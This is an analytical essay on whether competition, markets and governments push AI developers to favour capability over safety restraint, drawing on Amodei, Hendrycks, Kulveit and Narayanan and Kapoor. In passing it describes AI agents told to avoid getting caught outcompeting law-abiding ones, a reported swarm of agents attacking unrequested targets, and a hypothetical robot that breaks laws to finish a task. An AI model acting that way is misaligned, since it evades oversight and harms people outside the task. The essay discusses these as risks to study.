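# Whether markets and institutions favour AI capability over safety restraint

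## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The first and usually most expensive stage of building a model is pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. The company then refines it for particular uses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and expected the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing about 3.5-fold a year.

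Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards the company requires before it trains or releases more dangerous models. A typical clause has an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company restricts access to it. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

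Many observers of the AI industry believe that it systematically favours capability over restraint. They think that markets pay for what AI can do and not for holding back, that institutions prefer action to waiting, and that warnings change the direction of AI development without slowing it. The view has no founding text, and its versions differ in strength. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes industry insiders who say that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a broader claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain at all.

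### Three claims in one

The market part of the view is that customers, investors and prospective staff reward capability more than restraint. Testing it means comparing what happens to a company that ships a stronger model with what happens to one that holds a model back. But AI is sold in several markets, and incentives may differ between them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells a language model to competing firms that build products on it. In this model, competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not capture the full value that its safety spending creates for others. So the incentive to invest in safety could be weak for the company that trains the model and strong for the company that turns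 it into a bank's chatbot.

The institutional part concerns bodies such as governments, legislatures and regulators. "Action" here means building, funding and deploying AI, and "waiting" means holding off until someone understands the risk. These words can mislead because a legislature that acts on AI is often trying to make developers wait. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work, but delaying rules until the data are conclusive may leave society exposed. Major laws take years, while the best models improve from month to month, so slow lawmaking can favour fast development even if no official wants it to. This is a weaker form of favouring speed than an official choosing it, as Donald Trump did in response to a slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026. Alberto quotes Trump's reason, "whoever wins AI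 wins," in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The claim also holds that when researchers or executives warn about AI's risks, money and talent move into places such as a new company or a safety team, while capability grows about as fast as it would have anyway. Anthropic's history fits this, at least on the surface. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recounts how his worry about AI's risks led to a theory of how a careful company could reduce them, and so to founding a company that now competes at the frontier. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field."

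A company can sincerely warn that AI is dangerous and still race to build it. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the researcher Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hit the company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Any of these parts can be true while the others are false. A warning might fail to slow development because nobody believed it, which would be weak evidence about markets. Markets and governments might also both favour speed, yet a warning could still slow development if it led to a rule that bound every company at once. Dziuda's colleague Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may sometimes want such a rule, because shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Someone can also accept all three parts and still think the current pace about right, since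 the claim is about which way the incentives push, not how much restraint would be desirable.

### Restraint and safety work

Safety work is research, testing, monitoring and security meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Restraint is giving up speed, revenue or capability for the sake of safety. A company that employs a thousand safety researchers but releases every model on the planned day does a lot of safety work without showing any restraint. If a company has only five safety researchers, it still shows a lot of restraint when it shelves a finished model because they could not vouch for its safety.

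Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes the same distinction. He asks companies not only to invest in risk prevention but also to slow the rate at which capabilities improve, so that prevention can keep up. He calls this pacing, and it does not mean halting training. Eight months earlier, he had called even substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable." A single decision can include both safety work and restraint. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, which is safety work, and postponed pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January, which is restraint.

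The distinction matters because safety work often pays for itself. For instance, the maker of a chatbot that insults customers has a commercial reason to fix it. Tsoy's result concerns how much firms invest in safety against risks such as toxicity and misinformation. Even if it is right, it leaves open whether any firm would give up a three-month lead for the sake of safety.

Restraint also differs from the ability to exercise it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* puts particular weight on giving humanity the option to slow down if stronger evidence of danger arrives, which it calls "building the brakes". Rules for verifying a slowdown would count as brakes even if nobody ever used them, but they would be weak evidence of restraint until somebody did.

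### Externalities, public goods and two kinds of race

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. A factory that pollutes a river pays for its labour and fuel, but not for the visitors that a beach town downstream loses. *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017) explains that producers who ignore such costs make too much of the harmful product, while those who cannot get paid for the benefits they create for others make too little of the useful one. Bengio and colleagues give an AI example in which someone uses an AI system to make non-consensual intimate images, and the victims bear much of the harm.

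A public good is something that nobody can be stopped from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for every passer-by as well as the household that paid for it, so each household would rather a neighbour bought it. Safety research is similar to the extent that rivals can read and use the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, together with the large upfront cost of exploratory work, probably leave such research undersupplied. The comparison is imperfect because a company can keep its findings secret.

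In a race to the bottom, competitors lower a standard because their rivals do or might. For example, two towns that want the same warehouse each cut their business tax repeatedly. The warehouse goes where it would have gone anyway, and both towns collect less tax. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar process in which one AI company reduces its safety testing to release sooner, and its rivals, expecting to lose ground, do the same. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions barely change.

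Competitive pressure depends on how close the race is. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, treats this pressure as a slope. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be a company's probability of winning when it invests *x* in winning and its rival invests *y*. The pressure on the company is then ∂*p*/∂*x*, the gain in probability from a little more investment while the rival's stays the same. The slope is flat if chance alone decides the winner, or if the company is so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It can be steep when the rivals are close. Dafoe thinks an externality makes the race much worse. A company that cuts safety gets all of the extra chance of winning but bears only part of the extra risk.

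A race to the top is competition in which one firm's good practice attracts staff, customers or praise, so rivals copy it. For example, an employer offers six months of parental leave, applicants begin to ask other employers about it, and those employers follow. Amodei says this happens with AI safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and his account fits cheap practices better than expensive ones. Publishing a risk report takes a rival some staff time, but matching a delay means giving up sales. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi also objects that a company that races to the front to set an example draws its rivals into the same race.

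### What "outpace" can mean

People often say that capability outpaces safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), for instance, contains a warning that model development may outpace "safeguards, safety investments, and ethical baselines". Those are different things, and a company can fall behind on one while keeping up on another. The word has at least these meanings:

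- **Spending gap:** developers spend more on capability work than on safety work.
- **Growth gap:** capability improves faster than the means to control it.
- **Decision gap:** when speed and safety conflict, speed wins.

A hypothetical example with two companies shows the difference between them. Each company spends $1 billion in a year and three times reaches a release date before finishing a safety test.

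| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability spending | $900 million | $500 million |
| Safety spending | $100 million | $500 million |
| Dangerous abilities with a working safeguard, January | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dangerous abilities with a working safeguard, December | 14 of 14 | 14 of 20 |
| Releases delayed when the test was unfinished | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Company A has a spending gap of nine to one but neither of the other gaps, perhaps because safeguards are cheaper to build than the abilities they guard against. Company B splits its budget evenly, yet six dangerous abilities have no safeguard by December and the company has chosen speed every time. If each of Company A's delays lasted 20 days and cost $10 million a day in sales, it gave up $600 million, six times its safety budget. The ratio of safety to capability spending includes none of that loss.

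The gap that is easiest to quantify is therefore the least informative about restraint. The growth gap is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that capability and control have no common unit. Counting abilities with and without safeguards works in an invented table, but in practice people use proxies. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025 and that developers report results on responsible-AI benchmarks far less often than on capability benchmarks. The 55% rise in incidents is compatible with a growth gap, but it would also be expected if more people used AI or recorded incidents. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic concedes in the filing that new models could develop too quickly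 for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, but this describes a risk and does not measure the gap.

The decision gap comes closest to what people mean when they say that incentives defeat restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) frames the choice as essentially binary, restrain or advance. Companies also have intermediate options, such as a short delay or a release to selected customers, which a count of who "chose speed" would miss.

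### What "systematically" adds

The claim describes a pattern that persists across firms, leaders and years, so neither a few counterexamples nor a few reckless decisions can settle it. If one chief executive cuts corners and his successor stops, the problem was that chief executive. The claim predicts that a more cautious successor would soon face the same pressure and mostly give way, or lose ground to someone who did.

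The claim also predicts that capability will grow at much the same rate when the public mood changes. Amodei says that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023–2024, and that by 2025–2026 enthusiasm for AI's opportunities drove many political decisions. Steady growth across both periods would support the claim, but only slightly, because many other things changed in those years.

However, the claim would be empty if no number of counterexamples could count against it. A sensible test is the proportion of high-stakes conflicts between safety and speed in which companies chose speed. Outsiders can't see all of these conflicts. Companies have reason to announce the delays they are proud of and keep quiet about the tests they cut short, so public cases probably overstate restraint, although some delays also go unannounced, which has the opposite effect. Dafoe's slope suggests a more modest claim, that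 companies reliably choose speed when rivals are close and do so less reliably when one company is well ahead.

### Findings that would support or weaken the claim

| Part of the claim | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Markets reward capability more than restraint | Companies that hold back lose customers, funding or staff to less cautious rivals | Buyers, investors or insurers give better terms to companies that held back, or rivals copy costly delays without a law |
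| Institutions favour action over waiting | Governments of different parties and countries promote AI and reject or dilute binding limits | Binding limits stop or delay training runs or releases, and survive a change of government |
| Warnings redirect development without slowing it | After major warnings, capability and investment keep to their earlier path while new companies or safety teams appear | Growth slows after a warning, and no rival makes up the difference |

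Formal models can show when self-interest leads to a race to the bottom, but not whether those conditions hold among actual AI companies. The history of other technologies is mainly evidence about the institutional part of the claim, because it shows whether governments and professions have ever held back something profitable, and what made that possible.

Some findings should count for little either way. A larger safety team shows more safety work, which is not the same as restraint. A new safety framework is a promise, and the better evidence is whether the company keeps it when doing so requires sacrifice. Public calls for a slowdown are weak evidence unless the caller slows down. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow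 down without assurance that the other will not take advantage.

Delays and pauses need the most care because both sides cite them. A delay is good evidence of restraint if the company lost something by it, if no technical fault or chip shortage would have forced it anyway, and if rivals were close enough to profit. The evidence is stronger if the delay came before an accident, because a company that stops after one may be trying to limit the damage to itself. Even then, one company's delay slows the field only if the others do not make up for it. The part of the claim about warnings is the hardest to settle because it compares the actual pace of development with the pace there would have been without the warning, which nobody can observe.

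## The case that competition defeats restraint

On the structural view, competition rewards the AI companies that hold back least, whoever runs them. *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, is the best-known popular statement of this idea. Moloch was an ancient god to whom parents supposedly sacrificed their children, and Alexander uses the name for any race to the bottom, in business or elsewhere.

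One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each with a different owner. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critical reply on the blog Nintil, restates the numbers. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm that pollutes lowers every farm's profit by $1, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm has one, each owner makes $700. If one owner then unplugs his filter, he earns $999 and the others $699, so they unplug theirs too.

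If *m* farms pollute, each of them earns 1,000 − *m* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *m*. Unplugging a filter saves the owner $300 and costs him $1 in extra pollution, so he gains $299 no matter how many others pollute. A pact to use filters fails for the same reason unless someone enforces it.

In this story, the owners of clean farms change their minds, and nobody goes out of business. In another of Alexander's examples, rats fill an island until food runs short. Rats that spend some of their time on art leave fewer descendants than rats that only look for food, and after enough generations no rat makes art, without any rat having to change its mind.

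### How selection would work on AI companies

Suppose AI companies differ in how much speed and revenue they would give up for safety. A less cautious company releases its model earlier and wins customers who want the strongest one. Its growth attracts investors, who pay for more chips, and researchers, who want to use those chips. Its next model is therefore more likely to lead too. The cautious company now controls a smaller share of the industry, and its leaders can accept that or relax their standards.

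Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, grounds the argument in evolutionary theory. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, so they can hold for products. For example, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a monopoly, but people stopped using it as it became incompatible with many websites. Microsoft has since adopted the technology underlying its rival, Google Chrome, for its current browser.

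Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the average of a trait. It separates the two things that can happen to a cautious company. Let *z* be a company's caution and *w* the factor by which it grows in a year. If all companies start the year at the same size, then, weighting each company by its size:

change in average caution = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)] ÷ E(*w*)

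E means the average across companies. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is negative if more cautious companies grow more slowly. The other term in the brackets accounts for companies changing their own level of caution, by Δ*z*. Suppose two companies of equal size score 8 and 4 on an imaginary ten-point scale of caution. If the cautious one doubles in size and the other triples, average caution weighted by size falls from 6 to 5.6, although neither company has changed its policy. If the cautious company also relaxes from 8 to 6 to keep up, the average falls to 4.8, and two-thirds of the drop comes from the change of policy.

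A company with billions of dollars behind it can lag for years without closing, so this pressure would probably change frontier developers' policies more often than it would put them out of business. *Wetware's Default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a clause in one leading developer's safety framework that allows but does not oblige the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system first.

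Hendrycks is mostly concerned with selection among AI systems, and less with the companies that make them. In his scenario, businesses give AI agents a goal and some limits. If one business tells its agent never to break the law and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it tends to do better and spread. Managers who have seen months of good results stop checking the work. Hendrycks calls the traits that spread this way selfish, meaning that they help a system propagate at people's expense, whether or not the system has any intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word even to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors.

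Hendrycks cites the development of AI from Deep Blue to ChatGPT as historical evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and could learn other games, but people could no longer see why it chose a move. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither wanted nor predicted. Hendrycks concludes that the desire for performance has outweighed the economic incentives for safety. That may be right, but the newer methods were so much more capable that buyers never had to choose between a transparent system and a slightly better opaque one. This history therefore provides little evidence of how much they would have paid for transparency.

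### Private gains and shared benefits

Another argument is that people would neglect restraint even if selection were weak. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend not to supply a good that all their members want, because each member would give up more by contributing than they would get back. He made exceptions for groups whose members are compelled to contribute or individually rewarded for it, and for groups small enough that one member's share of the benefit outweighs the contribution.

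A company that trains a stronger model keeps the revenue. If it delays the model for safety, it bears the cost of the delay, while everyone shares whatever reduction in risk results, including the rival that took its customers. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about risks to civilisation, adds that people who look mainly at a technology's benefits get a head start on those who study its side effects first, so the optimists tend to end up with the money and the influence.

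Olson's reasoning also applies to politics. A few companies and their investors each stand to gain a great deal from fast development, so they have good reason to organise. Billions of people would benefit from restraint, but hardly any of them would gain enough personally to justify the effort of organising.

Amodei described this pressure in an interview with John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint, when Anthropic's revenue was about $5 billion a year. He said that pausing AI was "just not possible". He argued that geopolitical adversaries would carry on and that he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". He broke off before saying what he had proposed, so the remark is evidence that he felt pressure, but not of how strong it was. The belief that a pause is impossible is also convenient for someone who builds frontier AI. The pressure he described did not stop him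 from calling for pacing in September 2026.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from AI companies to whole economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems depend on them. In the US, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far.

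Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues worry that other states would come to resemble them if AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue.

Competition would bring this about without anyone intending it. A company whose staff check every decision is slower than a rival that lets AI decide. A state that insists on human soldiers and administrators faces the same disadvantage against other states. Existing rules add to the pressure, since employers pay social security contributions and follow safety standards for workers but face few equivalent costs for AI. People also stop training for jobs that look likely to disappear, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that resist this pressure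 to lose out eventually to those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not stop this before it goes too far, because the economy, culture and the state can weaken one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Having the state share out the wealth that AI creates could also backfire, because people would come to depend on the state just as it stopped needing their taxes.

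This is a forecast, and the paper's own figures show that labour's share of US output had stayed remarkably stable for over a century. Outside income also does not always detach a state from its people. *Wetware's Default*, for example, counts Norway's sovereign-wealth framework among the successes of long-term governance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects more fundamentally that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a serious gap for the question of restraint, because whether developers keep making AI more capable is part of the dispute. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might struggle to reverse their loss of influence once capable AI exists.

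### Does caution decide which companies prosper?

Selection acts strongly on caution only if caution has a large effect on growth, since otherwise the covariance in the Price equation is close to zero. There is some reason to think the effect is large. *Wetware's Default* gives 2025 figures showing that the gap in skill between the best AI model and the tenth-best had narrowed from 11.9% to 5.4%. When models are that close, customers of a company that delays can easily switch to a rival.

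But safety might also help a company compete. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win large business customers. That would make the covariance positive for the kind of care that customers notice. But a bank may pay more for a reliable model and still be unwilling to wait six months for it.

Luck may matter more than either. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei on "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading the fastest-growing AI companies. In evolution, chance can outweigh selection when a population is small, and a handful of frontier developers over a few years is a very small population. Developers replace models within months and copy what works, so selection should act faster on models and working practices than on companies. This fits Hendrycks's version of the argument better than the version about firms.

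*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* also objects that Alexander assumes near-perfect competition, in which a company fails if it spends money on anything that doesn't increase profit. Most real companies can afford some spending of that kind. A developer with high profits or patient investors could survive a delay, although one that needs new investment for its next training run might not.

### Can anyone bind all the companies at once?

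Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent competitive struggles and so defeat selection, but says it would have to be unprecedented. One obstacle is that the United States and China are home to rival developers, and neither government can bind the other's companies. Another is that some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Wetware's Default* argues that others can then adapt these models and come near the frontier without paying to train one from scratch, so an agreement among the largest companies would leave out many people.

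On the other hand, few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and one supplier held over 75% of the AI chip market, according to the same essay's 2025 figures. A government that wanted to slow development would have few companies to deal with, and those companies could more easily watch one another. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* points out that most real dilemmas repeat, so people can punish a cheat in the next round. Its example is a cartel that cathode-ray tube makers formed to scale down production as demand fell. Competition law can get in the way of such cooperation. In 2007, US regulators objected even when the only two satellite radio companies, both losing money, wanted to merge.

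Concentrated ownership can change the outcome in the lake example. Suppose a few owners buy up the farms. Someone who owns *k* farms pays $300 for each filter, but each filter saves him *k* dollars because the cleaner water benefits all of his farms. Four equal owners would have 250 farms each and lose $50 on every filter, but three would have about 333 each and gain about $33, so all three would install filters without a pact or an enforcer.

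However, this works only because the pollution harms the polluters. If it drifted to a town downstream, even a single owner of all 1,000 farms would leave the filters off. An AI catastrophe would harm the companies too, but most of the harm would fall on everyone else. Having few companies therefore makes an agreement easier to reach and enforce, but it doesn't give them enough reason to want one. *Wetware's Default* predicts that a few large developers will instead alternate between racing and lobbying together for light rules that burden smaller competitors.

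### Do harms arrive in time to punish the careless?

Customers quickly punish a careless company when they are the ones harmed. They cannot punish it if the harm comes only after the company has won the market, or is so severe that no market remains. In Hendrycks's scenario, managers who drop their checks after months without trouble save money until the failure. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may never be an obvious failure, because rapid economic growth could mask people's loss of influence.

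Small failures come early and may reveal the habits that would later cause a large one. If companies that leak customers' data also tend to skip tests for dangerous abilities, then customers who leave over a leak also punish the skipped testing. This effect may be limited, because a company can polish its product and still neglect the risk of a rare catastrophe that no customer has seen.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* offers a more general reason for hope, which is that people can anticipate danger, whereas natural selection responds only to what has already happened. People can see a meteorite coming and act before it hits. Investors and lawmakers can likewise respond to a danger before it does any damage, provided they believe the forecast.

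Even when a harm appears early, customers may not single out the company responsible. If one developer's accident turned the public against AI in general, careful developers would lose customers too. Their caution would have given them no advantage, though the accident might give governments a reason to impose rules on all developers.

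## The case that markets can pay for safety

There are two well-known arguments that AI companies can profit from safety. Amodei argues that a company can make safety one of the things its rivals compete on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that customers with something to lose won't rely on AI they can't control, so anyone who wants to sell to them has to offer AI they can control. All three accept that competition can also erode safety.

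### How a race to the top would work

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He means getting rivals to copy careful practices, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Safety practices can spread through published research. If Anthropic publishes a better way to detect misuse, a rival can adopt it without paying for the research. But publishing also gives away any commercial advantage the method brought, so a company would publish its best safety methods only if it valued safety for its own sake or expected the gain to its reputation to outweigh the loss to its product.

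Amodei gives the most detail about recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says that rivals' interest in a practice grows "almost without fail" after a few recruits tell those rivals that they chose Anthropic because of it. He does not say how often the rivals then adopt it. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who objected to this strategy earlier, doubts the reasons recruits give. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic have to fit in there, so they may praise a practice that played no part in their decision. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. They might still adopt it, but could drop it once they noticed that good candidates kept applying anyway.

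Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers and the media, where he says a similar dynamic appears "sometimes". He compares all of these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people pursuing their own interests can produce a good result that none of them planned. He thinks people underestimate the effects because they are implicit and scattered. He may be right, but this also makes them hard to check. He doesn't name a practice or a rival in his account of the recruits, so an outsider can't count how often the dynamic has worked.

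Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to stick to its mission, and he takes this record as support for the strategy. If accurate, the record is good evidence of restraint but poor evidence that markets pay for it, since Anthropic would not have lost revenue on a choice that customers rewarded. In those cases, staff, reputation or imitation had to make up for the lost revenue.

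### Does the careful company have to lead?

Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company, which can do more to raise the others' standards. He admits that this creates a "real tension", because leading also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. A company choosing between leading and following closely therefore has to weigh the extra influence it would gain by leading against how much more it would speed up the field.

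If Anthropic took the lead in AI, it could speed up both safeguards and dangerous AI, and the risk depends on which speeds up more. Suppose that, with Anthropic in second place, AI capable of causing a catastrophe arrives in eight years and adequate safeguards arrive in nine. If Anthropic takes the lead, rivals copy its practices, and the safeguards arrive in seven and a half years. But the rivals also work faster to catch up, and the dangerous AI arrives in six. The world then has dangerous AI without adequate safeguards for 18 months instead of 12. If the race had brought the dangerous AI forward by only one year, the gap would have shrunk to six months.

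Zvi thinks this is a bad trade. He calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so in his view rivals copy practices that would not prevent a catastrophe and also reach dangerous AI sooner. Someone who thinks careful operation is most of what safety requires would value the copying much more. The dispute about the race to the top is therefore partly about how hard AI is to control, which evidence about markets cannot settle.

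Anthropic may also be more worried about coming second than Amodei's footnote suggests. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the company commented "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic works from that view, it could treat almost any acceleration as part of its safety strategy.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was preparing to go public and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. This supports Amodei's claim that a company can be careful and still succeed, but it doesn't show that Anthropic succeeded because it was careful, since customers may simply have preferred its models. Karpf thinks that technology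 develops in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation decides which uses make money.

### Why a customer might insist on control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and their argument does not depend on any company setting an example. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work before the products do much good or harm. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

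Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and a major reason was that people struggle to foresee how a complex model will fail. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the sepsis. But hospitals were already using the tool when this weakness was discovered, so buyers do not always check for such failures first.

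Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such cases that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner shuts it down and its maker has to redesign it. An organisation would not trust such a system with anything more important, so a developer has to show that its system behaves well in minor uses before it can reach the most valuable ones.

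Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main commercial evidence. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and had the best safety results. Cruise moved faster and had worse results. A regulator took away its licence, and by early 2025 it was due to close. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes, but four companies are a small sample, and they left the case of the fourth, Tesla, open. They also say that regulation played a "small but helpful role", but losing the licence was a large loss for Cruise, which needed it to operate. The case is therefore better evidence that buyers and regulators together can reward safety than that buyers can do so alone.

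Programming is a harder test because AI spread through it so quickly. In the 2026 Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides their work roughly into thirds, which are deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the code and answering for it. AI has shortened the writing, and engineers now spend the time saved on the other two. If he is right, companies do pay for control, mostly by paying for their engineers' time. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asks whether companies built around AI from the start might hand over much of that judgement too. Those companies would need AI reliable enough to work without a person catching its mistakes, so they might pay more for reliability while having fewer people able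 to notice a problem.

### Safety for buyers and safety for outsiders

Buyers notice some kinds of safety, such as reliability, data protection and obedience to instructions. Safeguards against misuse and loss of control mostly protect other people. Sellers have quite different reasons to provide these two kinds of safety, as two invented examples show.

Suppose an insurer wants AI to process 100,000 claims a year, and each mistake costs $400 to fix. One system costs $1 million a year and gets 2% of claims wrong. A more careful one costs $1.5 million and gets 0.5% wrong.

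| | Cheaper system | More careful system |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Mistakes | 2,000 | 500 |
| Cost of mistakes | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost to the insurer | $1.8 million | $1.7 million |

The insurer saves $100,000 by choosing the more careful system, and the system's developer earns an extra $500,000 that can pay for the extra care, even if nobody involved cares about AI safety in general.

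Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. *AI as Normal Technology* uses this example to explain why a model can't easily distinguish misuse from marketing, since each request may look innocent. The developer could instead watch for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests. Say this would cost $1 million a year, plus $500,000 in lost sales to honest marketers blocked by mistake, and would save strangers $10 million in fraud. The strangers would gain far more than the developer would lose, but the developer has no way to charge them, because they don't buy the model and most don't know they are at risk. The criminal does pay for the model, and he wants it to follow his instructions.

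Some failures harm both buyers and outsiders. Amodei describes an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. No business wants agents that do this, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the problem as well as a moral one. That incident did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the prospect of paying for such a disaster may give it too little reason to prevent one. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar exception, noting that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort if the company had already brought down civilisation.

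Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that companies often race to the bottom when the harm from poor safety falls on others, and that regulation has to fill the gaps markets leave. Social media is their example of a market that failed in this way. A car crash is fairly easy to trace to the car, but researchers still dispute what social media feeds do to people, so neither customers nor regulators punished the companies quickly. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media.

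### Can outsiders buy their own protection?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse should come less from AI developers than from the people under attack. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training stop fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them. This partly solves the problem of who pays for safety, because a company can buy its own email filter, even though it could never have bought a safeguard from the criminal's AI supplier.

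The journalist Derek Thompson calls Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay one of the best and wisest he has read about AI, but asks what follows if it is wrong. He accepts that AI is changing jobs slowly and worries much more about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption. They agree that an attacker can do harm without the reorganisation a business needs to adopt AI, but argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

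Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download it, yet it became mainly a tool for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. They admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that teenagers once brought down leading shopping and search sites. They also list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks. Many of these have little money to spend on security, so the market would protect a bank much sooner than a village school. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for much of the shortfall, but describe governments' record so far as underwhelming.

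*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects to the broader inference. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. If the later effects came much faster, a record of careful early buyers would be weak evidence about them.

### When the developer is the user

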